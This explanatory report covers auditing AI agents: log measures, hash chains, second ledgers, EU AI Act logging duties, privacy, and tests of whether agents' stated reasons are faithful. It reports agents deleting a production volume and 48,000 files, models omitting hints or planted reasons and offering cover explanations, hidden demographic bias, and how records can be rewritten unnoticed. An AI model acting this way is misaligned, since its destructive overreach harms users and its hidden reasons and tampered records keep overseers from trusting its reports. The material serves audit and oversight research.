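Nian and colleagues list five conditions a record must meet before an auditor can say what happened, whether it broke a rule and who was responsible. Each condition has two measures. "Relevant" actions are those that matter to some policy, such as tool calls, approvals and handovers.

| Condition | What the auditor learns | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable actions | What the agent did | *Action coverage*: relevant actions with any trace in the log ÷ all relevant actions. *Record fidelity*: the average share of necessary details that the log keeps for each of those actions |
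| Coverage of the whole run | The context, including retries, blocked attempts and approvals | *Phase coverage*: phases visible in the log ÷ phases that occurred. *Gap burden*: the total length of the missing phases |
| Checkable rules | Whether the agent complied | *Decidability*: rules that the log can settle ÷ all rules. *Detection delay*: the time between a breach and the moment the log could reveal it |
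| Chain of responsibility | Who stood behind each action | *Completeness*: relevant actions with a full chain ÷ all relevant actions. *Depth*: the average number of links the log reveals |
| Protected evidence | Whether anyone could have changed the log unnoticed | *Strength*: 0 for no protection, 1 for append-only, 2 for hash-chained, 3 for signed. *Verification cost*: the time a check takes |

The measures come in pairs because a log can score well on one and badly on the other. If a log lists every database call but omits the queries and results, its action coverage is 1 and its fidelity is close to 0. A log with 90% phase coverage might be missing one step or a thousand. The paper defines a run as auditable if it meets a threshold on each main measure, but it gives no guidance on where to set the thresholds, so a deployer cannot yet look up whether 0.90 is good enough.

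Suppose the supplier's agent handles a batch of hardship requests in 40 relevant actions. It looks up the accounts, applies the rules, obtains approvals, writes to the customers and sends four instructions to the billing system. The log omits the four billing instructions, so it contains only 36 actions. Half of those depended on an approval that the log records without naming the approver. That leaves 18 actions that can be traced fully to a named person.

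| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Action coverage | 36 ÷ 40 | 0.90 |
| Phase coverage | 4 ÷ 5 | 0.80, with a gap burden of four steps |
| Completeness of the chain | 18 ÷ 40 | 0.45 |
| Decidability | 3 ÷ 5 | 0.60 |

The last figure concerns five of the supplier's rules. An auditor can tell from the log whether the agent looked up each account before deciding, whether it offered anyone a third payment plan, and whether it told refused customers how to object. The auditor cannot tell whether a member of the hardship team reviewed the accounts with medical equipment, or whether a manager approved fee waivers above €50, because both depend on who the approver was.

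Nian and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a rule depends on a certain field and no relevant entry contains that field, the log is not enough to decide whether the rule was followed, however many entries it has. They admit the result is not deep, but the supplier can use it to work out what to fix. Storing the approver's identity would raise decidability from 0.60 to 1 and the completeness of the chain from 0.45 to 0.90. Logging the account lookups in more detail would change neither figure.

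If an auditor cannot tell whether a rule was followed, they have not found a breach. But a company should not benefit from failing to keep records, or it would have a reason never to store the approver's name. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) suggests a sensible solution, in which the auditor reports the rule as undecidable, names the missing record, and counts a lost log as a separate record-keeping failure. Zhao also co-wrote Nian and colleagues' paper.

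The measure of decidability covers only rules that a computer can check. Adding fields to the record would not let anyone determine whether the agent treated a worried customer considerately.

### Hash chains and signatures

A hash function turns any text into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. A good hash function makes it practically impossible to find two texts with the same hash. In a hash chain, each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it.

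Here is a three-entry log of the refusal. The fingerprints are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Content | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02. Looked up the account and found two failed plans | GENESIS | 7c1e |
| 2 | 10:03. Refused a third plan under rule 7 | 7c1e | b94a |
| 3 | 10:03. Told billing to start the 14-day countdown | b94a | 20d7 |

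The software computes each entry's fingerprint from that entry's content and the previous entry's fingerprint. The first entry has no previous fingerprint, so the software uses a fixed word instead. The logging software in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) uses "GENESIS".

Now suppose that after the complaint an employee changes entry 2 to "Passed the case to the hardship team".

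1. The new text gives a different fingerprint, 5f08, which does not match the b94a stored with entry 2.
2. The employee replaces b94a with 5f08 there. Entry 3 still contains b94a as its previous fingerprint, so a check fails at entry 3.
3. The employee corrects entry 3 as well, and its own fingerprint becomes e3c2. The log now passes every check.

A chain therefore exposes a careless edit but not a thorough one. A thorough edit can be caught only if the supplier gives the latest fingerprint, 20d7, to someone outside the company before the dispute begins. That person can later see that the log ends in e3c2 instead. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that checks agents' tool calls from a separate computer and makes the latest fingerprint available for this purpose. The paper acknowledges that only an outside copy can expose a complete rewrite by someone with full access.

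An outside copy also protects the end of the log. If the employee deleted entry 3, the first two entries would still form a valid chain. Ojewale and colleagues write that an auditor can recompute a log's chain to confirm that nobody has truncated the log, but this detects missing entries at the end only if the auditor knows where the log should end.

Digital signatures make a rewrite harder. The software signs each entry with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An employee without the secret key could recompute the fingerprints of entries 2 and 3 but could not sign them. If the supplier holds the key, however, somebody there can still rewrite the log and sign it again, because a valid signature proves only that someone with the key signed those exact words.

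Neither technique can show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the log is complete. If entry 1 falsely stated that the customer had mentioned no medical equipment, the chain would protect that statement just as it protects the account number. If the software had never written entry 3, the other two entries would still verify, and the log would have no record of the countdown.

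### A second record

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this limit in *Hearsay*. They added a hash chain to the records of the coding agent Aider, then made its harness write false entries. The harness left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never produced in another 14. The chain still verified in all 28 runs.

Records can also have accidental gaps. SWE-agent, a widely used research agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sends three in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and requests a single call, but the saved record contains neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of runs, 19 of 28 records had gaps of this kind, though each record looked complete.

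Reading a record carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second source. Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 records, then asked people and models whether these and unaltered records had been tampered with. A majority of three human readers flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the clean ones. The model that best distinguished the two groups flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the clean ones. Another model flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the clean ones.

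Dai and colleagues then kept a separate ledger outside the harness's control. It recorded every message between the harness and the model, every program that started and every file that changed. Software compared the two records, treating anything missing from the agent's record as an omission and anything found only there as an invention or a rewrite. The researchers settled the comparison rules before a final set of runs, and the method caught 64 of 66 alterations with no false alarms on 84 clean records.

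Recording actions as well as messages helped the ledger expose tampering. In another experiment, the harness changed a failed software test into a pass before the model saw the result, so the false result also entered the ledger's copy of the conversation. But the ledger had separately recorded that the test program ended in failure, which exposed the false result in all 11 runs that had a failure to hide.

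This is the strongest evidence so far that a second record works, though all of it comes from coding tasks of at most seven minutes. A second record also cannot correct a mistake that both records share. If the supplier's account history gave the wrong date for a failed plan, the agent's log and an outside ledger would both repeat it.

Many organisations already have a second record. The supplier's billing system, for example, presumably logs the instructions it receives, so an auditor who compared that log with the agent's would find the four missing actions. The comparison is more convincing if different people control the two systems.

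Zhao applies the same idea to a promise that many companies make, that "a person approves every external email". Nobody can check that promise as worded. In Zhao's example, a hypothetical firm has to specify the policy and its version, the emails and dates it covers, the records that would show whether the promise was kept, who writes those records, and a rule for reaching a verdict. Its narrower claim is that in March, a person approved each external email with an attachment before it was sent, through a server that recorded the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint. The evidence comes from the agent's log, the approval server and the mail system.

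- One email matches in all three records, so it complied.
- Another went out after somebody clicked to confirm it in the agent's chat window. The approval server's complete log contains no approval for it, which is enough to prove the claim false.
- The mail system shows four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's signed log contains only three. Since people could use the same account, the auditor cannot tell who sent the fourth.

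A company can expect to have much more trouble proving that its controls always worked than a critic has in finding an exception. One bad email is enough to disprove the claim, while proving it requires records that would have revealed any bad email. Neither a click nor a proper approval shows what the person understood.

### What current agents keep

Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks, the software on which companies build agents. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three had an append-only log, but the framework wrote it itself, and the other thirteen had no such log. A language model made these judgements from the source code. A model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16 and also found that none met the standard.

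Nian and colleagues also try to measure how far agents fall short and whether they could do better. They acknowledge that all three of their studies use tools that members of the group built.

In one study, a program called Agent Audit scanned the code of six well-known open-source agent projects and reported 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. The scan did not measure record-keeping, but Nian and colleagues argue that projects which neglect basic security are unlikely to meet the stricter demands of an audit. This inference is plausible but indirect. The count should also be treated with caution, since only 134 of the findings were in the tool's highest confidence tier. A later version reported 680 findings in the agent software OpenClaw, then classed 615 of them as probable false alarms, mainly because OpenClaw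 deliberately gives its extensions wide powers.

There is stronger evidence that better records add little delay. A program called Aegis intercepts each tool call before it runs, checks it against the rules, and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It then writes a signed record of the decision, linked to the record before it. Across 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. A model often takes between one and thirty seconds to respond, so a user would be unlikely to notice.

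Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a test and wrongly stopped 6 of 500 harmless calls. The group chose the attacks itself, so this is weaker evidence of how Aegis would handle new ones. Aegis records which component made a call but not everyone who delegated the task to that component, so a supplier that installed it might still score low on the chain of responsibility.

The remaining study describes a way to identify which agent wrote a passage when the logs are gone. The method slightly alters how each agent chooses its words, according to a secret pattern that an auditor with the keys can later detect. In teams of four to six agents, it attributed 82–87% of the text correctly. In a harder test, after the researchers had removed every agent identifier, it attributed only 22–24% correctly, though other methods reached at most about 4%. The technique has to be running before anything goes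 wrong, and it identifies only authorship, so it could not recover the name of a person who approved a payment plan.

Nian and colleagues have not yet fully audited one working system and did not study commercial products. The delay figure is good evidence that slower performance is a weak excuse for not keeping signed records. It is still unknown whether those records would be enough to settle a real dispute.

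### Flight recorders and audit trails

The idea of giving machines a record for investigators is older than LLM agents. In 2017, the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" for robots, modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder. In *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022), Winfield, van Maris and colleagues developed the proposal into a draft open standard. The box stores the robot's sensor readings, motor actions and control decisions.

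Like a flight recorder, the box has limited space and overwrites its oldest data. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) notes that an aircraft's recorder typically holds 17–25 hours and a car's can hold as little as 30 seconds. These short records are enough for a collision, which people notice at once, but would be of little use to the hardship customer, who might complain weeks after the refusal.

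The box also had the more ambitious purpose of explaining a robot's decisions. Some experimental robots have an "ethical governor", a separate component that evaluates possible actions against ethical rules. According to *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), recording the governor's internal states would reveal "exactly why the robot made an incorrect decision". This expectation is reasonable if the governor works through rules that a person can read. An LLM has no such component, and its reasoning trace may not give the real reason for its decision.

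Ojewale and colleagues instead record how an organisation built, approved and changed its system. In one of their hypothetical cases, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage, and the customer complains months later. The bank needs to know which version of the model was running, what instructions it had and who had approved them, but this information is scattered across configuration files and emails. An audit trail puts it in one chained log. Each approval or exception to the usual controls has its own entry, with the name of the person who decided, the reason and the scope.

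Their prototype is a small Python library, which they have not tested in a real investigation. As Nian and colleagues point out, it tracks the model's life cycle, not the agent's individual actions. It has entries for training and release, but none for a retry or a call to the billing system.

The hardship case needs both kinds of record. The action log can show that the agent refused the plan on 3 March, while the audit trail can show who wrote rule 7, who released that version of the agent, and whether anyone had tested it on customers with medical equipment. Ojewale and colleagues warn that the order of events does not prove that one caused another. If refusals rose the week after a new release, the trail would give an investigator reason to examine that release, but a cold winter and larger bills might have caused the rise.

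### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and support monitoring after it goes on sale, according to the wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*. Under Article 19, the provider, usually the product maker, must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change these periods.

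The duties for most high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but nine days earlier the EU published a law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that postponed them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, they now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The same dates apply to Articles 19 and 26. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay.

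Zhao describes the state of those standards in September 2026:

- The European standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval.
- The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft in August.
- An early draft on agent identity from the Internet Engineering Task Force required logs that reveal tampering. Its minimum fields included the action an agent requested, but not details such as an email's recipient.
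- A draft from the American standards agency NIST covered the documentation of datasets and models, and left whole systems for later.

The detail in these standards matters because Article 12 mostly describes what logs are for, and lists specific fields only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls will not satisfy the article when people and AI work together, since many failures come from confusion about who delegated or supervised what. A court might not read the article so broadly, but the supplier's missing approver illustrates the problem.

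Many agents will have no logging duty under the Act. A coding agent like the one at PocketOS is not normally high-risk, and the hardship agent may not be either. Six months is also a short time to keep logs that may be needed in a dispute. If the hardship agent refused the plan on 3 March, the supplier could delete the log in September, while a claimant under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive generally has three years from learning of the harm, the defect and who is liable. A company that wants to defend its decisions has a reason to keep its logs longer, but privacy law may not let it keep everything.

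### Privacy and deletion

The GDPR requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. The Omnibus confirms that the AI Act does not affect these rules. The hardship record contains a customer's debts and the medical condition of her husband, who never contacted the supplier. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that these rules conflict with detailed logging but leave the solution to others.

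Deletion looks incompatible with a hash chain, since removing an entry breaks it. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by separating the personal details from the chained entry:

1. The system encrypts the customer's message and stores it next to the entry.
2. The chain includes a fingerprint of the message, not the encrypted message itself.
3. When the retention period ends, the system erases the encrypted message and adds an entry recording the erasure.
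4. The fingerprints are all still there, so the chain still verifies.

An auditor can then prove that the agent received a message and refused a plan, but can no longer read what the message said about the oxygen concentrator. The decision may be impossible to judge even though the log is intact. The supplier should therefore keep the message for as long as the customer can realistically challenge the refusal, and longer if she has already challenged it.

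A fingerprint can also reveal what the supplier erased. If the original text was short or predictable, someone could guess it, compute the fingerprint of the guess and check whether it matches. A field containing only "oxygen: yes" or "oxygen: no" takes at most two guesses. Adding a long random number to the text before computing the fingerprint, then erasing the number along with the text, prevents this.

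Leaving unnecessary details out of the log is better still. Ojewale and colleagues recommend recording facts about a message, such as when it arrived, instead of its full text wherever possible. They also warn against using logs as an excuse to monitor staff. This applies to the approver's identity, which made two of the supplier's rules checkable but is also personal data. Most auditors would need only a staff number and proof that the person belonged to the hardship team. The supplier could keep the name in a separate file and release it if someone disputed the approval.

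### Records split between companies

When several companies are involved, as at PocketOS, an investigator has to match entries across logs whose clocks and formats may differ. A shared reference number passed along with each request makes this much easier, and Zhao recommends logging one for every external action.

Companies may also refuse to share logs that contain trade secrets or other customers' data. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that each company publish a signed pointer, which identifies an entry and gives its fingerprint and a few harmless details, such as the model's version. A court that later obtains the entry can check whether the company has changed it since publishing the pointer. But a pointer cannot show that the company has disclosed every entry that matters.

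For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to meet its duties. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model. A deployer that is neither the provider nor a supplier needs its own contract clause. The unsolved problems that Nian and colleagues list include how several companies could reach a joint verdict without any of them seeing the complete record.

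A single company cannot easily falsify all the records if different organizations keep their own. In the final set of runs by Dai and colleagues, the model's provider had kept its own copies of all 708 calls, and they matched the researchers' ledger exactly. The electricity supplier could ask its model provider to store copies of the agent's calls, so that the customer would not have to rely on the supplier's records alone. But a second company would then hold the details of her husband's illness.

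## Testing whether the stated reasons were the real ones

Suppose the electricity supplier has a complete, signed record of the refusal, and another company holds a copy. The record lists two failed payment plans and rule 7 as the agent's reasons. An auditor can then be confident that the agent wrote those reasons on 3 March, but the agent may still have refused because of something it never wrote down, such as the customer's postcode.

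Nobody can yet read a model's reasons directly, so most tests of faithfulness change what the agent reads or writes, then compare the effect on its decisions with the reasons it gives. Many researchers skip this step. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used reasoning traces treated them as a way to interpret the model.

### A trace, an explanation and a confession

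An agent writes a reasoning trace before it acts, an explanation if somebody later asks about the decision, and a confession if somebody accuses it of causing harm. Some of these are better evidence of the agent's motives than others.

The reasoning trace is the best record of an agent's reasons because it can affect the action. A model produces each word from the text before it, so a sentence in the trace can change what comes next. But the model might have reached the same decision whatever it wrote, in which case the trace doesn't explain it. The trace can also omit something that influenced the decision.

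An explanation written afterwards is weaker evidence, because the model generates it from whatever the conversation still contains, not from a stored account of how it reached the decision. If the product has removed or condensed the trace, the model has little more information than an outsider reading the same transcript.

An agent's confession has the same weakness, and a leading question can make it worse. "Why did you break your rules?" assumes that the agent broke them, and chat models tend to agree with their users, which is known as sycophancy.

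The PocketOS agent's confession included claims about its actions and a claim about its reason. A complete action log could confirm that the agent had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume, but no log could confirm that it deleted the volume because it guessed this would affect only staging. That reason is plausible, but most people would suggest the same one after reading the transcript.

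An investigator could test the claim by rerunning the last few steps on a copy of the system, with the same model version and instructions. Suppose the agent deletes the volume in 30 of 100 reruns. The investigator then adds a line to the tool results stating that the live site also uses this volume. If the agent now deletes it in only 2 of 100 reruns, the wrong guess probably mattered. If the figure stays near 30, the agent would have deleted the volume anyway, and the reason in the confession was wrong.

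The investigator could also ask the agent the same accusing question after runs in which it broke no rule. If it often confesses then too, its confessions are very weak evidence. An apology adds nothing to the evidence. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds and then apologised. The apology shows only that the model could recognise a situation that calls for one.

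### Changing something that should not matter

To look for an unstated reason, a tester chooses a factor that should not affect the decision and writes pairs of cases that differ only in that factor. The tester runs the agent on both cases in each pair, counts the pairs in which the decision changes, and checks how often the agent's stated reasons in those pairs mention the factor.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes an influential early test from 2023, in which Turpin and colleagues added misleading features to models' instructions, such as an answer supposedly suggested by an expert. These features changed the models' answers but did not appear in their stated reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The reasoning traces that left out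 the hint tended to be longer, so a long trace is not necessarily complete.

Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models, 498 questions and the same kinds of hint. The models' disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and depended more on who made the model and how they trained it than on its size. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. A deployer that stores only its agent's final messages could therefore lose most of what the model disclosed.

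How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the hint. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) found that models acknowledged correct equations more than 80% of the time, but often used simpler hints without mentioning them. Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A supplier worried about postcodes has to test postcodes, because a good result with another factor is weak evidence that the model would disclose using them.

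Training can make models more open about using hints. In a number puzzle from *CRoS* (2026), seven models all dropped the correct answer, 1, for a hinted 0. The model trained with the paper's method wrote that the number should be 0 "to match the provided answer". This explanation would let a reviewer see why the answer was wrong, but the training had not prevented the error.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, applied this kind of test to decisions much more like the supplier's. Seven models decided whether to interview job candidates, approve loans or admit students. Another language model read a few of the applications and suggested factors that might matter. For each factor, the researchers' software produced two versions of each application, one with the factor and one without. It flagged the factor if decisions shifted in one direction more than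 chance would explain and the models cited it as a reason in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision changed.

In one of the loan tests, the two versions differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where its decision changed. In one pair, it treated the applicant's debts as an insurmountable problem in one reply and decided in the other that good credit outweighed them. An auditor who saw only one of these replies would have found nothing odd about it.

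The hidden preferences about sex and race in the hiring task all favoured women or Black candidates by about 3 to 5 percentage points. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift, fair or not. Some of the factors they found, such as Spanish fluency, could be good reasons to hire someone, and the employer would have to judge whether they were relevant to the job.

### Two hundred pairs of hardship requests

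The supplier could run a similar test on its hardship agent. The hardship rules give no weight to where a customer lives, so the supplier takes 200 past requests and makes a copy of each, replacing the postcode with one from a poorer area. In this invented example, the two decisions differ in 30 of the 200 pairs, and the agent's reasons mention the postcode in 6 of those 30. The disclosure rate is 6 ÷ 30, or 20%.

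Thirty changed decisions are a small sample, so the true rate could be quite different. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed rate, 0.20, *n* is the number of changed decisions, 30, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The formula gives a range of about 10% to 37%. The supplier can reasonably conclude that the agent usually doesn't mention the postcode, but can't tell whether the agent discloses it in one case in ten or one in three.

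Some of the 30 changes may be random variation unrelated to the postcode. When the supplier reruns the 200 original requests unchanged, 8 decisions flip. If 8 of the 30 changes are also random, the postcode caused the other 22. The disclosure rate is then 6 ÷ 22, or about 27%, if all six mentions belong to those 22. If the mentions are spread evenly across all 30 changes, the rate stays at 20%. Nobody can tell which changes were random, so the supplier should report both figures.

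The direction of the changes helps show whether the postcode had any effect. Noise should change decisions in each direction about equally often. Suppose the agent refuses only the poorer postcode in 26 of the 30 changed pairs and only the original postcode in the other 4. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tests. The difference of 22 pairs makes the agent's refusal rate 11 percentage points higher for the poorer postcode.

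The test can easily miss smaller effects. Arcuschin and colleagues used 2,500 loan applications and found an effect of 3.7 percentage points for religion. In 200 pairs, an effect of that size would produce only about seven extra refusals, which would be hard to distinguish from noise. The supplier also has to check that changing the postcode doesn't change anything else relevant, such as which regional support scheme the customer can use.

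The disclosure rate also depends on what counts as a mention. The judge model's instructions in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguish traces that never mention a hint, traces that mention it without relying on it, and traces that use it as a reason. If two of the supplier's six mentions only dismissed the postcode as irrelevant, the agent gave it as a reason in 4 of 30 cases, or 13%. Arcuschin and colleagues would count a dismissal as disclosure. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A supplier should therefore choose its definition before seeing the results.

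None of this shows whether the postcode affected the decision about the customer whose husband needs oxygen. To find out, the supplier could run her request 50 times with her own postcode and 50 times with another. If the agent refuses the plan 49 times with her postcode and 48 times with the other, the postcode probably made no difference in her case, even though it affects other customers. The supplier would still have to fix the agent, because a preference for richer areas would be unfair even if the agent disclosed it every time.

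### Altering the reasoning

A tester can also change the reasoning trace and see whether the decision changes too. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports several such tests on a large language model. In one example, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those people own at least four. The model correctly multiplied 0.30 by 0.24 to get 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning and let it continue, it got 6% and chose the wrong answer, so the reasoning had affected the result.

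They also cut the reasoning short at different points and asked for an answer. The full reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of fairly easy science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. Without any reasoning, the model could already answer 96% of the easiest science questions but only 28% of the algebra problems, so it needed the reasoning much more in algebra.

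Two further tests checked whether the reasoning helped the model in some way apart from its meaning. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots made the model no more accurate than giving it no reasoning, which suggests that it was not just using the extra length to calculate. Rewording the reasoning made little difference to accuracy, so the useful information was probably in the meaning rather than the phrasing. These results come from a 2023 model that typically wrote about four sentences of reasoning, and current reasoning models write far more.

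Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models' answers usually depended less on their reasoning. This may be partly because larger models can answer more questions without it. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* examined whether the pattern held for other models, and its title suggests that low measured dependence on reasoning may reflect accuracy.

*Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) applied the idea to an agent running on GPT-4o. It reversed the logic of the agent's first reasoning step, let the agent continue from there, and used another model to compare the new answer with the old one. It counted a violation when the answer stayed essentially the same despite the contradiction.

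| Type of question | Violations |
|---|---|
| General knowledge | 92% |
| Scientific reasoning | 96% |
| Mathematics and logic | 20% |

In one test, the agent had to start from the premise that humans were not causing global warming, and it still ended with nearly the same answer as before. Khanzadeh calls such reasoning traces "Reasoning Theater", but also reports that the agent often noticed the contradiction and corrected it in a later step. If the trace includes that correction, a reader can follow how the agent got from the false premise to the answer, which is arguably the purpose of a trace.

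The percentages also need caution. Khanzadeh describes a set of 500 queries but reports results from 30 traces, and the three percentages cannot all come from testing 30 traces once each. A rate of 96% requires at least 23 traces and a rate of 92% requires at least 12 more, for a total of at least 35. The gap between mathematics and the other subjects is more believable because it matches what Lanham and colleagues found.

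The supplier would learn more by altering a judgement in the agent's trace that the records don't settle, such as whether the customer's lost hours are likely to be temporary, than by altering a fact the agent can check. If it changed "two plans have failed" to "no plan has failed", a good agent would see from the account history that this was false and refuse the plan anyway.

A bad step can do damage well after it appears because, as Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verify Before You Commit*, agents store conclusions from their reasoning and act on them later. They call a step "faithful" if the available evidence supports it, which is different from asking whether it caused the decision. The PocketOS agent's guess about staging may well have caused its decision, but nothing the agent had checked supported the guess.

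### What models disclose when asked

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested the explanations models give after answering. They planted a reason in the reasoning trace, so they knew in advance what caused the answer. They asked three models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, that almost always included Albert Einstein. They then started the model's reasoning with an instruction to leave him out and a reason for doing so. The reason was either extreme, such as hatred of humans, or plausible, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused his name. Afterwards they asked the model why it had not mentioned him.

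| Model | Still named the item: extreme reason | Still named the item: plausible reason | Disclosed the extreme reason | Disclosed the plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

Without a planted reason, the models named the expected item more than 99% of the time, so the trace clearly affected their answers. But they rarely disclosed the extreme reason, and instead gave respectable explanations, such as the aim of including scientists from a range of fields. At least some of the models could detect the planted text, since the private reasoning behind one reply described an "emotionally charged instruction".

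The disclosure rates may be too low, because they appear to include runs in which the model had named the item and the question about leaving it out made no sense. If so, DeepSeek-R1 could have disclosed plausible reasons in as many as 63% of the runs in which it left the item out. The same correction barely changes the figures for extreme reasons. A model might also deny the planted reason because the words were so unlike its usual output, which would be less worrying than failing to disclose a reason it had produced itself. The experiment is still a warning to anyone who relies on an agent's explanation, because the models disclosed extreme reasons least often, and those are the reasons a reviewer would most want to know.

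Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, studied how agents divide responsibility for a shared result. They ran 800 agents on one model, Llama-3.3-70B, and compared them with 764 people who had played the same game. Each player chose one of nine places to look for food, and the places with more food carried a higher risk of a predator attack. Players were then paired, and each pair went to the midpoint of their two choices and shared the gains or losses. Each player divided the credit or blame between the two of them.

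Like people, the agents took more responsibility when they had made the riskier choice, so their answers were not arbitrary. After an attack, people tied blame more closely to who had taken the risk, while agents tied it less closely. People who gave more weight to their partners when choosing tended to be less self-serving when dividing responsibility. In agents, this link disappeared once the researchers controlled for how far apart the partners' choices were.

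Okada and colleagues conclude that overseers should not rely on agents' self-reports alone. That is sensible, though the study tested whether the reports matched other behaviour, not whether they were true. It covered only one model, far from the strongest now available. The agents' judgements also followed their own risk-taking less closely after a failure. This result is more useful to someone reading a confession, because failures are what people ask agents to explain.

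### Inferring the reasons from many decisions

If an agent has made hundreds of similar decisions, an auditor can estimate how much weight it gave each factor without reading its stated reasons. The usual tool is logistic regression, which finds the weights that best predict the agent's yes-or-no decisions. The auditor then compares these weights with the ones the agent reported using.

*Whose Alignment?* (Weller and Barkett, 2026) did this for five models that judged loan applications from a German dataset of 1,000 past cases. Each application listed 20 factors, such as the length of the loan, the applicant's employment and whether the applicant was a foreign worker. The estimated weights predicted the models' decisions well and revealed differences between the models that accuracy alone would have hidden. On a balanced sample of 600 cases, DeepSeek-v3.2 approved 5.5% of applicants and GPT-5.4-mini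 approved 68%, but both agreed with the bank only about half the time.

The models also rated how much each factor mattered in each case. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated foreign-worker status as "HIGH" in 56.8% of cases. Weller and Barkett contrast these ratings with Claude's decisions, which they interpret as giving too little weight to protected characteristics compared with the bank. On their measure, the bank's weight for foreign-worker status was 0.13. Claude's was 0.15 at first and fell to 0.03 after the researchers described the bank's policy to it. The ratings therefore clearly conflict only with Claude's later decisions, since its earlier ones gave the factor slightly more weight than the bank did.

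An overall score can hide the most important disagreement. Suppose the hardship agent's stated weights are 3 for failed plans, 2 for the size of the debt and 0 for the postcode, but its decisions imply weights of 3, 1 and 2. Weller and Barkett compare sets of weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets have the same proportions and 0 when they have nothing in common. Here the similarity is 11 ÷ (√13 × √14), or about 0.82, which looks like good agreement even though the agent relies heavily on the postcode. The supplier should therefore compare the weights one by one.

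Estimated weights show patterns that may not be causal. If customers in poorer areas tend to have older debts and the analysis omits the age of the debt, it may attribute the effect of that age to the postcode. The method can also miss a factor that matters only in combination with another, such as medical equipment at an address that faces disconnection. It is a good way to find suspicious factors in decisions the supplier has already recorded, and the supplier can then test those factors with matched pairs.

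### Tasks too hard to do without a trace

Some researchers think these results make traces seem less useful than they are. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) accepts that traces leave things out, but examines whether they contain enough for developers to monitor a model. It compares a trace to a scratchpad. A person doing long division on paper may not write down every thought, but would probably get it wrong without the paper, so the paper shows a good deal about how they reached the answer. Similarly, if a model cannot do a task without writing out intermediate steps, those steps should appear in its trace.

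The tests that altered the reasoning support this view, since answers depended on the trace much more in algebra and mathematics than in questions the model could answer from memory. The view also explains why some of the hint experiments had such discouraging results. A model can adopt a suggested answer without working anything out, so it doesn't need to write about the suggestion.

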